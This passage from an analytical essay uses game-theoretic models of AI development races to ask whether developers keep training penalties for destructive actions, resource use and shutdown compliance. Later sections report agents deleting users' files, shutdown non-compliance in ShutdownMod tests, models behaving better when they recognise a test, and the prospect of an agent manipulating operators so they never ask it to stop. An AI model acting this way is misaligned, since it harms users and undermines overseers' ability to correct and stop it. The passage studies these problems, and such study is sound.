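A large enough subsidy to only one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can afford to spend heavily on safety. Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely. The result also assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win.

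Whether it is best to subsidise the most safety-conscious developer depends on why it is careful. Suppose it believes safety is hard to achieve, while its rival believes safety is almost automatic. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the careful developer than the rival. This advantage is unreliable when their beliefs differ less, and subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful often reduces safety. The result also fails when any developer can cause a disaster, as could happen with agents already in wide use.

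A developer may instead be careful because it thinks a disaster would be worse. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tested, subsidising its less careful rival was then safer than subsidising the careful developer. If the careful developer gets the subsidy, the rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to make up the difference. If the rival gets it, the rival gains a lead and has less need to cut safety, while the careful developer won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove them in general. They also assume that every developer wants to win, so the results may not apply to one that cares only about safety.

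Cheap compute does not necessarily make the race safer, partly because developers can spend it on performance. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) studies rewards that developers earn by behaving safely, and finds them a safer choice than sanctions when nobody yet knows how risky the technology is. This suggests paying developers to keep a restraint penalty instead of making all their training cheaper, although someone would have to check that they had kept it.

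### Models in which cheaper safety helps

In the racing-to-the-precipice model, reducing the safety penalty κ has the same effect as widening the capability spread, and the risk falls or stays at zero. Danger in that model comes only from skipping precautions, so a system with full precautions is safe however capable it is. A smaller penalty gives developers less to gain by skipping precautions and creates no new way to take risks.

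The race model of Han and colleagues works in a similar way. When unsafe development brings a smaller speed advantage, safe development becomes better for everyone at a lower risk of a setback, and it also spreads by imitation at a lower risk. If unsafe developers are 1.1 times as fast as safe ones instead of 1.5 times, the first threshold falls from 33% to 9%, but the second falls only from about 78% to about 70%. The second threshold stays above 67% however small the speed advantage becomes, because the faster developer wins the whole prize. Reducing the speed advantage therefore always helps in this model, but sometimes too little to change what developers do.

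Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and choose the measures that provide the most safety in return. If a developer will sacrifice 0.05 of performance and a better impact penalty reduces κ from 0.05 to 0.03, the developer has 0.02 left for interruption rehearsal. Redwood Research warns that developers don't necessarily choose this way.

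These models differ from the ones with risk compensation in one main assumption. A safety advance can backfire only if developers are holding back something valuable because it is dangerous, and the advance makes them willing to release it. If they are already deploying as much as they can build or sell, or if whether to keep the penalty is their only decision that affects risk, the advance makes the race safer.

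Halving the accident rate can lower or raise total accidents in the same market, depending on how much accidents cost firms at the start. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that build products on a language model and bear the cost of its accidents, which rise in proportion to its use. The paper covers everyday errors such as bad advice and excludes catastrophes. When all firms have the same costs, their output is proportional to 1 minus the cost per unit, where 1 is the most any customer would pay. Suppose production and access to the model cost 0.4 per unit and accidents cost 0.1. By this formula, with other costs unchanged, halving the accident rate raises output by 10% and cuts total accidents by 45%. If accidents instead cost 0.5 per unit at the start, firms sell very little because of them. Halving the accident rate then multiplies output by 3.5, and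 total accidents rise by 75%.

### What developers' behaviour would show

There is little evidence yet on which assumption fits AI developers. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that safety concerns were barely limiting deployment when it was written, but this could change as systems become more dangerous. A commenter on the post agreed that developers were not holding back much and thought they might never. Since then, Anthropic has announced its vulnerability-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, without releasing it. A developer that withholds a model because of its dangers meets the main condition for risk compensation, since better safeguards could lead it to release the model.

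The best evidence would be companies' records of what they refused to let agents do because of risk, and whether they allowed it after a penalty improved. Useful measures include how long agents may run unattended, which permissions they receive, and how many irreversible actions need human approval. If a better penalty halves accidents per unattended hour, total accidents fall unless it also causes unattended hours to at least double. Use of agents may be growing quickly for other reasons, so a before-and-after comparison could exaggerate the penalty's effect. A company that introduced the penalty in its coding agent several months before its office agent would provide a better comparison. If it relaxed limits on the coding agent first, and cited the lower accident rate as the reason, that would be good evidence of risk compensation.

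Researchers would also need to wait long enough for behavior to change. Studies of road safety disagree about how far drivers compensate for safer cars. *Notes on risk compensation* argues that some may miss the effect because drivers take time to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits. AI companies might respond sooner because they measure their agents' failures directly, but customers may take months to trust an agent with more dangerous work. A study that ended soon after the penalty improved could record fewer accidents and miss a later increase.

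## Whether developers can see that a rival kept its penalties

The keep-or-drop game covers a single race. When developers compete again with each new model, a developer may keep a penalty it would otherwise drop, but only if its rival would find out about the change and respond by dropping its own.

### Repeated races and the detection lag

Suppose two equal developers play the keep-or-drop game once per model generation. Each keeps its penalty until it learns that the other has dropped one, and from then on drops its own in every generation. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The detection lag, *L*, is the number of generations before a rival learns of the drop. The result depends on three other quantities:

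- *g* is what a developer gains per generation by dropping its penalty alone.
- ℓ is what each developer loses per generation when both have dropped their penalties, compared with both keeping them.
- δ (delta) is the discount factor, the value a developer puts on the next generation's payoff relative to this one's. It is lower for a developer that is impatient or expects the competition to end soon.

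A developer that drops its penalty gains *g* in each of the first *L* generations and loses ℓ in every generation after that. With discounting, the gains add up to *g*(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) and the losses to ℓδ^L/(1 − δ). Keeping the penalty is worthwhile as long as the losses are at least as large as the gains, which simplifies to

δ^L ≥ *g*/(*g* + ℓ)

With the usual values of η = 0.8 and *m* = 6, and with κ = 0.05, the threshold is 10.4%. A penalty that prevents an 8% chance of disaster falls below it, so both developers would drop the penalty in a single race. Each expects 0.600 per generation if both keep it and 0.552 if both drop it, and a developer that drops it alone expects 0.614. So *g* is about 0.014, ℓ is 0.048 and *g*/(*g* + ℓ) is 0.22. If δ = 0.8, then δ⁶ is 0.26 and δ⁷ is 0.21, so restraint survives a lag of six generations but not seven.

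At κ = 0.20, *g* rises to 0.153. The loss ℓ stays the same, because two developers who have both dropped the penalty are level again whatever the value of κ. The ratio is now 0.76, and restraint holds only for lags of up to one generation. The table gives the longest lag at which restraint holds for other values of *p*.

| Disaster probability *p* | κ = 0.05 | κ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 generations | less than 1 |
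| 8% | 6 generations | 1 generation |
| 10% | 15 generations | 1 generation |
| 20% | any lag | 4 generations |

Detecting a dropped training penalty within one generation is hard, because the developer sets the penalty during training and rivals can't test the model until its release. By then, they may have started training their next one. Developers could therefore sustain a penalty that puts them at a small disadvantage even if rivals noticed a drop slowly, but rivals would have to notice almost immediately if the disadvantage were large. Shorter horizons make this harder. If δ is 0.5 because developers expect the race to end soon, the tolerable lags in the example fall from six generations to two and from one to none.

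The formula assumes that a disaster wipes out one generation's payoffs and that competition then resumes, which suits a serious but recoverable accident. If a disaster ended the game permanently, a developer that dropped its penalty would risk all its future payoffs, and restraint would be much easier to sustain. With *p* at 8% and κ = 0.05, a developer would not gain by dropping its penalty even if the rival never found out. At κ = 0.20, restraint would be sustainable with a lag of 12 generations instead of one.

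False alarms also matter, because under a grim trigger a developer that drops its penalty never restores it. Suppose rivals always detect a real drop after one generation, but in some generations a developer wrongly concludes that the other has dropped its penalty. With *p* at 8% and κ = 0.05, restraint is still worthwhile if false alarms occur in up to 72% of generations, though it wouldn't last long. At κ = 0.20, restraint stops being worthwhile once false alarms occur in more than about 5% of generations, because a developer that expects restraint to break down soon anyway has little reason to pass up a large gain now.

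### Stopping for good

Two papers by Fudenberg and Koh study what rivals can see of each other when they choose how far or how fast to develop. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms decides only when to stop developing for good. Until then, both advance at the same speed. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The leading technology exposes both firms to a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the danger lasts until both have stopped.

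If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. A firm that expects its rival's level to stay the same will reach that limit when the rate at which further development would raise its profits falls to the rate at which disaster threatens. The firm stops there because it knows that its rival will see it stop and, facing the same calculation, will stop too, so neither gains by going further.

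Competition still raises the ceiling, the hazard level at which both firms stop. In one example from the paper, the prize grows at a rate of 0.3, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises as technology advances. If the firms always split the market evenly, both stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If a lead wins a larger share, equivalent to a decisiveness of 1 here, they stop at 0.8.

If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the first firm to stop falls behind its rival in the meantime and is still exposed to the disaster. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. However, the delay may have to be very long. In the paper's worked example, a race leads to disaster after 1 unit of time on average, but endless racing is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. Stopping together is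 worth 8.5 times as much as racing to the end in that example, so a firm can gain by stopping first even if its rival responds slowly.

If news arrives fast enough, both firms stop in finite time, but they may overshoot the ceiling because each would rather stop second. Fudenberg and Koh show that the average overshoot is at most of the same order as the average detection lag. A firm that outlasts its rival gains only the extra profit it earns before it learns that the rival has stopped. This gain is too small to justify holding out for long, since both firms lose value while they both continue.

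Faster detection can backfire when firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm in the worked example sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to reach its rival, the firms can still stop together at the outset, although endless racing is also an equilibrium. If the news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. Since both wait, neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.6 units, a rival that is willing to stop would respond so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

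This setback occurs only when the firms deeply distrust each other. By the paper's formulas, each firm in the worked example must put the chance that its rival would ever stop between about 7% and 12%. If each firm puts that chance at 50%, faster news never makes things worse.

### Slowing down while capabilities stay hidden

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows firms to slow down and speed up again. As described earlier, racing is the only lasting outcome when the effective hazard is low, restraint and racing are both possible when it is intermediate, and racing at top speed is not an equilibrium when it is high. Fudenberg and Koh derive the two boundaries from how fast a firm can outrun safety research and what it gains by doing so:

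lower boundary = (top speed − speed of safety research) × (gain from own progress − loss from rival's progress)

upper boundary = (top speed − speed of safety research) × gain from own progress

In the earlier example, top speed was 1, safety research advanced at 0.5, and a firm's profits rose at a rate of 2 with its own progress and fell at a rate of 1 with its rival's. This puts the boundaries at danger levels of 0.5 and 1. Below the lower boundary, both firms do better if both race than if both hold back, so no threat can make them hold back. Between the boundaries, the threat of a race is enough to keep both firms at the pace of safety research. If either ever speeds up, both race from then on. If safety research advanced at 0.9 instead, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint would be possible at much lower levels of danger.

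Hidden capabilities weaken that threat. A firm that races secretly until deployment reveals its progress builds a lead that its rival can never close, because both are moving at top speed by the time the rival responds. The higher the hazard, the longer this lag can be before restraint fails. With the example's values and a constant hazard above the safety line, the paper's formula gives a longest lag of 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, restraint holds however long the lag is. One unit is a long time here, since a firm racing for that long would multiply its profits about sevenfold if its rival stood still.

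Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Openness helps here because firms can use what they learn to punish a rival for speeding up, whereas in the 2013 model secrecy was often better.

### How keeping a penalty differs from halting

A developer that halts gives up all progress during the halt, whereas one that keeps a penalty gives up only κ and continues to compete. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is also irreversible, but a developer that keeps its penalty in one generation can drop it in the next. A developer therefore loses much less by being the first to keep a penalty than by being the first to halt. Waiting for confirmation could still be a problem when both developers have already dropped their penalties, because each might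 be willing to restore its own but prefer to see the other do so first.

Keeping the penalties also achieves less than stopping does in *Racing to Ruin*, where the danger is gone when both firms stop. Two developers that keep their penalties still build more capable agents, and they remove only the part of the risk that the penalties prevent.

Halting is also easier to observe than keeping a penalty. A firm that races in secret must eventually deploy its technology to profit from it, and its rivals then discover how far it has got. But deploying an agent doesn't reveal what reward the developer trained it with. The detection lag in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* ends at release, whereas rivals checking for a dropped penalty can only start looking for evidence then, and may never find conclusive evidence.

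### The chance of being found out

Users, as well as rivals, might respond to a dropped penalty. Han and colleagues include a chance that an unsafe developer is found out, and nobody then uses its product for that round. In their main example, the market is worth 4 units a round, safety precautions cost 1 unit, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two safe developers earn 1 unit each per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 2.4 units, unless it is found out, when it earns nothing and the safe developer takes the whole market. The first to finish also wins a prize of 10,000.

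In a short race, most of a developer's payoff comes from the prize. Safe development is best for all the developers when the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, but unsafe development spreads by imitation until the risk exceeds 78%. If everyone is safe, each developer wins half the prize on average. If everyone is unsafe, each still wins half on average, but 1.5 times as fast, which is worth 0.75 of the prize if there is no setback. A 33% risk of a setback makes the two payoffs equal.

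Which approach developers imitate depends instead on its total payoff against safe and unsafe competitors. A safe developer wins half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one. It wins both 1.5 times as fast, so its total is 2.25. The unsafe total falls below 0.5 only if the risk of a setback is above 78%.

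The chance of being found out hardly changes this range. In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 units a round, so losing 2.4 units of sales matters little. Under the paper's payoffs, the upper threshold is 77.5% if no unsafe developer is ever found out and 76% if every one is found out in every round. Han and colleagues also considered a case in which a developer that is found out loses its sales in all later rounds, and the results for short races stayed the same.

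In a very long race, developers live off their sales, and the chance that unsafe developers are found out strongly affects whether safe development spreads. If they are never found out, it spreads when the setback risk exceeds 64%. That threshold falls to 40% if they are found out a quarter of the time, and if they are found out half the time, safe development spreads at any risk. It then spreads even when the setback risk is below 33%, where unsafe development would be better for all the developers because precautions cost money. For AI agents, exposure should therefore discourage a developer that depends on steady sales much more than one that expects to win a decisive lead before customers react.

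The model also includes developers that start safe and then copy their competitor's last move, which they always see. In Fernández Domingos and Han's version, described earlier, such strategies become dominant as the danger grows. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the most common strategy is to be unsafe throughout when the maximum setback risk is 10%, to start unsafe and then copy when it is 60%, and to start safe and then copy when it is 90%. Even at 90%, restraint depends on what the competitor does, so a developer couldn't follow this strategy without seeing whether its competitor kept its penalties.

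If inspectors can watch only a few developers, which ones they choose may matter. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* simulates the same race on networks that determine who competes with whom. When every developer had four competitors, the results barely changed. When a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few, unsafe development became much less common. The paper suggests that interventions targeting a well-chosen minority could influence the rest.

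### What outsiders can learn about each penalty

Developers seldom publish the weights in their reward formulas, so a rival usually has to infer them from what a developer reports and how its agents behave. This works better for some of the three penalties than for others.

| Penalty | What outsiders can measure | What else could explain a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | Destructive actions in tests and reported accidents | Training on good examples, or software that blocks dangerous commands |
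| Budget penalty | Tokens, tool calls and permissions used per task | A more efficient model, or a limit set by the product |
| Interruption rehearsal | Responses to stop requests | General obedience, or recognition that the request is a test |

The best public source on impact penalties is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* card discloses the reward for leaving users' edits alone, but a rival could not learn from its description of that training how heavily the reward was weighted or whether OpenAI kept it for the next model.

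System cards also report how agents behave, but this can mislead rivals about how a developer trained them. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reported a destructive behaviour rate of 0.019% in internal simulations, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. A rival might infer from this sixfold increase that OpenAI had weakened an impact penalty, but OpenAI described training GPT-5.6 specifically to avoid overwriting users' data. The card attributed the behaviour to overeagerness to finish the task and to assuming that anything not clearly prohibited was allowed. Destructive behaviour can increase even when a penalty hasn't changed, because a stronger drive to finish tasks can outweigh it.

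The rates are also so low that an outsider would struggle to check them. Confirming a difference between 0.003% and 0.019% with the usual statistical confidence would take roughly 67,000 trials of each model. Accidents among customers provide evidence sooner, because customers run millions of tasks. The card came out in June, and by July 20 Vaughan was writing about files that GPT-5.6 had deleted for users. Evidence of this kind of private harm can appear within weeks of release.

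However, customers experience the whole product, not just the model. Vaughan describes further protections in OpenAI's coding tool, including a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach, rules on when it needs approval and a detector for dangerous commands. If a developer dropped an impact penalty and relied on these protections, customers might see no more accidents than before, but anyone using the same model without the protections would be at greater risk.

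Developers also test each other's models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model as better aligned than other developers' models but still sometimes taking reckless or destructive actions. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview covers tests of destructive actions, monitoring of behaviour during training and comparisons with other developers' models. Such comparisons could provide the monitoring that a repeated game requires, though a developer has an interest in finding that its own model does best.

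Some disclosures concern individual cases. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, describes a model that was asked to end one evaluation and took down every user's evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Such a case shows that the model had not learned enough restraint, but it doesn't show whether the developer used a penalty. A developer that looked less carefully would have had nothing to report.

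Budget penalties are the easiest to check, though only partly. Customers who pay by the token can see how many an agent uses, and anyone can count its tool calls on a standard set of tasks. If a new model used twice as many tokens or calls for the same work, a rival would have reason to suspect a weaker penalty. Permission penalties are harder to check because violations are rare and depend on the situation. In the office tests described earlier, only about 5% of runs involved an unauthorised shortcut.

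### Testing for interruption rehearsal

Interruption rehearsal is the hardest to detect in normal use, because customers rarely stop an agent and find that it resists. Rivals would have to rely on tests such as ShutdownMod, published in October 2026 and described earlier. In principle, any rival with access to a model could run this test.

The results depend heavily on how the test delivers the request. When agents could check a signature on each request, Biyani and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply no more than 0.3% of the time on any benchmark. When the requests arrived as unverifiable plain text, non-compliance on command-line tasks rose to 3.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 23% for Fable 5. A rival that tested only signed requests would think the two models equally well trained to stop, and would miss the large difference that appears with plain-text requests.

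Non-compliance may also be sensible. Fable 5 obeyed only one of 32 fake stop requests planted in files, so its reluctance to stop without proof may reflect caution about who was asking. On command-line tasks with the signature check, 39% of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious, although few of those agents used the check. Failures after a successful check are stronger evidence of poor rehearsal. In tests built from recorded developer conversations, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed the request was genuine.

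Agents may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 or higher for the standard benchmarks, 0.79 for the recorded conversations, and 0.81 for transcripts of real use. Tests built from real work are therefore harder to recognise, and developers can't train on them if the testers keep using new conversations.

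Even a perfect score on ShutdownMod would not cover everything rehearsal is meant to achieve. Biyani and colleagues point out that it tests whether an agent stops when told to, but not whether the agent tries to prevent anyone from telling it. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would appear fully compliant.

### What a finished model can't reveal

Good behaviour can come from several kinds of training, so it is weak evidence that a rival kept any one penalty. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only the initial training on large amounts of data and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The released versions had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two kinds scored very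 similarly on a range of safety tests, including one in which a model could cheat on a coding task.

If Gemini's reinforcement learning had included an impact penalty, a rival running those tests could hardly have told whether Google had dropped it. Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other companies' models and notes that it may change in future versions. The tests also weren't designed to detect side effects during day-long tasks, where a penalty might make more difference.

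A bad result is more informative than a good one. Suppose 90% of models trained with interruption rehearsal would pass a shutdown test, and 60% of models trained without it would also pass because they generally follow instructions. If a developer initially thinks its rival is equally likely to have kept or dropped rehearsal, a pass should raise its confidence that the rival kept it to 60%, while a failure should lower it to 20%. A pass alone would not be enough in the earlier example with κ = 0.05 and *p* = 11%, where a developer needed to be at least 63% confident that its rival would keep the penalty before keeping its own.

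Plaut's experiments suggest that a penalty's effects might last after a developer drops it. If they do, tests could show little change until the developer trains a new model from scratch. This could add a generation or more to the detection lag, and at κ = 0.20 that extra delay would be enough to undo restraint in the repeated game.

Developers can't always tell how their own models will behave. After reviewing cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that it is still hard to reliably identify the most concerning behaviours before release. In a separate report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. An outsider could easily mistake such an error for a deliberate cut in safety, which would be a false alarm in a repeated game.

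### Audits and disclosure duties

An audit of the training itself would avoid most of these problems. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes training tasks that can be audited this way. The software records what the agent did to the computer, such as which files it opened, and calculates the reward from that record by a fixed rule. Anyone with the record can recalculate the same reward without running a model. Because the rule depends on a command's effects, an agent can't escape it by phrasing the command differently.

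An auditor could use such records to check whether a deletion lowered an agent's score, and by how much. The auditor could then tell a full penalty from one that the developer had quietly halved, which no test of the finished model can do reliably. The auditor would also need to know that the records were complete and that the released model came from that training run. Otherwise, a developer could keep records of one run and release a model from another.

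Existing disclosure duties don't go this far. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, and according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did so by the deadline, in varying depth. xAI challenged the law in court, partly by arguing that its training methods are trade secrets. A federal district court upheld the core requirements, and the case continues. A developer could raise the same objection to publishing its reward weights, and with more reason, because the weights would directly help a competitor.

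The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Secure Privacy notes that under Article 53 they must also give technical documentation to the businesses that build on their models. According to a text posted by Writing Partners (2026), California and the EU have also passed laws requiring transparency about the risks of frontier AI. A developer might mention a penalty in its risk reports, but it could comply by describing its tests and safeguards in general terms.

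Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers out of 100 on what they publish. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index suggests that the major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the whole industry is most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use the models and how the models affect society. Only the first two concern training, and disclosing them would not reveal a reward weight.

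The AI Act comes closest to revealing whether a developer kept its penalties where it requires providers to document for regulators how they trained a model and what they designed it to optimise for. That documentation could include a restraint penalty. But providers give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, and those bodies must keep it confidential. A regulator could therefore learn that a developer had dropped a penalty without the developer's rivals finding out.

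## What the market rewards

A rival may never learn what reward a developer used in training, but customers see how the resulting agent behaves. In the keep-or-drop game so far, the value of winning is fixed and customers care only about performance. Both assumptions affect whether a developer keeps its penalties.

### The prize and the number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or outperforms people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

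When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe means a loss of 200 for every firm, and the chance of one is 40%. The winner expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects −80. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would rather win the race than let a rival win it.

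Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. By analogy, extra funding might make developers more likely to keep their restraint penalties in a small field and less likely to keep them in a crowded one.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

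A developer has two reasons to go faster than would be best for the industry. Speed improves its chance of winning, and its rivals bear part of the resulting danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much each reason contributes in an illustrative scenario.

Three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable. A slower lab arrives later but learns more about safety before each advance. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

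Consider a lab deciding whether to take one more month. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because the rewards come later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. In return the danger falls, but a delay at one lab makes only a third of the industry safer. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if the same delay at all three labs would reduce the danger by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, in which 1% is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe when risks are small. In general, for *n* labs:

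required reduction = *nr* + *m*(*n* − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *m* is decisiveness per month of lead (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (0.5). If a common rule delays every lab by a month, no lab falls behind the others, and a reduction of 0.25% is enough to justify the delay.

The table shows how the labs behave under each combination of incentives. The 37 months is calculated from Gan's formula.

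| | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A shared rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize accounts for 91% of that reduction if Gan does it first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds needs three times as much risk reduction before it will give up any advantage in the contest.

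These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets decisiveness at the level that makes racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average and the uncounted danger explains the rest. If the chance is below about 11.8%, no level of decisiveness makes the labs spend that much.

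Halving the prize's share of industry value from 50% to 25% slows the race enough to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Halving decisiveness has the same effect, because the formula multiplies the two. The chance is 53% with two labs instead of three, and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

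The prize corresponds to enmity in the keep-or-drop game. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth three times what a losing lab keeps, so a loser gets a quarter of what a winner gets. This gives an enmity of 0.75, close to the 0.8 used so far. Halving the prize's share makes the prize equal to what a loser keeps, which lowers enmity to 0.5. At κ = 0.05 and *m* = 6, the smallest *p* at which both developers keep the penalty then falls from 9.7% to 6.5%.

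Gan models research speed, so applying the result to a penalty goes beyond the paper. In an earlier example, a penalty delayed a developer by three weeks. Three racing labs would accept that delay only if using the penalty at all of them reduced cumulative hazard by about 5.7%. A common rule would justify the delay for a reduction of about 0.17%. Racing labs could therefore reject many useful penalties whose effects fall between those figures.

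Labs would also slow down if none could get ahead. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would choose the same pace as under a common rule. Each lab's research would then advance and endanger all of them equally. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, which restores some of the competition.

### When competition makes products safer

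The labs in Gan's model care about the eventual prize but not about revenue from customers along the way. Customers, however, can make restraint profitable. In Tsoy's model, firms build products on a language model and pay for its accidents. A travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency that prevents such errors has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors. Because part of this gain comes at the competitors' expense, firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

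Suppose five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accident costs. By Tsoy's formulas, each firm then collects about 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximise the firms' joint profit. But adding competitors can still make each product less safe. Under the same assumptions, each of the five firms collects about 20% less data than each of two firms would, because it sells less and so has fewer accidents to prevent.

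The company that provides the underlying model has weaker incentives to invest in safety, because its safety work benefits every firm using the model, but the firms keep part of the gain when they bargain over fees. The provider may therefore invest too little, even if the firms would collectively be willing to pay for more. This matters for restraint penalties because the provider usually trains the agent. Tsoy finds that larger fines for accidents and audits that enforce a minimum standard each raise safety investment, though very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market.

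Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that additional safety training costs money without making the AI less useful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly distinguishes everyday accidents from catastrophes. It predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because such work is hard to separate from improving the product. But it argues that frontier companies neglect research on catastrophic risks, and cites accounts of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

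### Releasing first or waiting for a rival

Competition can also affect how long a firm tests its product before release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms with technologies that may be unsafe. Each can release immediately and find out then whether its technology is safe, or test for one period and release in the next. A firm whose technology proves unsafe after release pays damages and withdraws it.

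This example uses their payoffs with invented numbers. The market is worth 1 unit per period, and an unsafe release costs 10 units in damages, which the firms split if both release. The two technologies rely on the same methods, so they are either both safe or both unsafe. There is a 10% chance that they are unsafe, and testing would always reveal this. An untested release loses an average of 0.1 units in its first period. If both firms test first, each expects to earn 0.45 units.

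But the firm that releases first keeps more of the market later. If it keeps 70%, releasing early brings an extra 0.18 units in the second period, more than the 0.1 it loses in the first. Both firms therefore release untested technology, and each expects 0.40 units. If the first firm keeps only 60%, it gains 0.09 by releasing early, which doesn't cover the 0.1 loss if its rival waits. If the rival also releases early, however, the firms share the loss and each loses only 0.05. Each firm therefore releases early if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the "fear of missing out". At 55%, both firms wait.

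The opposite problem arises when testing reveals little. Suppose the chance that both technologies are unsafe is 20%, damages are 7 units, and only a real release shows whether they are safe. If both firms released immediately, each would expect to gain 0.1 units. But a firm that waited while its rival released would learn from that release whether the technologies were safe, and would expect to gain 0.32 units even if entering late left it with only 40% of the market. A firm that released alone would lose 0.12 units on average, so neither releases, and a technology that would have been profitable on average never reaches the market.

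A developer could treat dropping a penalty the same way, letting a rival try it first and copying the rival if nothing goes wrong. This would slow the race only if problems showed up before they did lasting damage. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can limit the harm to one period by withdrawing an unsafe technology. If the possible disaster is rare or irreversible, a rival's first year without problems would provide little reassurance.

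### Customers in the keep-or-drop game

Now suppose customers mark down an agent trained without a penalty by *v*, measured in the same units as κ. A developer that drops its penalty gains κ in performance and loses *v* in appeal, so its advantage is κ − *v*. Both developers keeping the penalty is then stable if

*p* ≥ (η/2)(1 − e^(−*m*(κ − *v*)))

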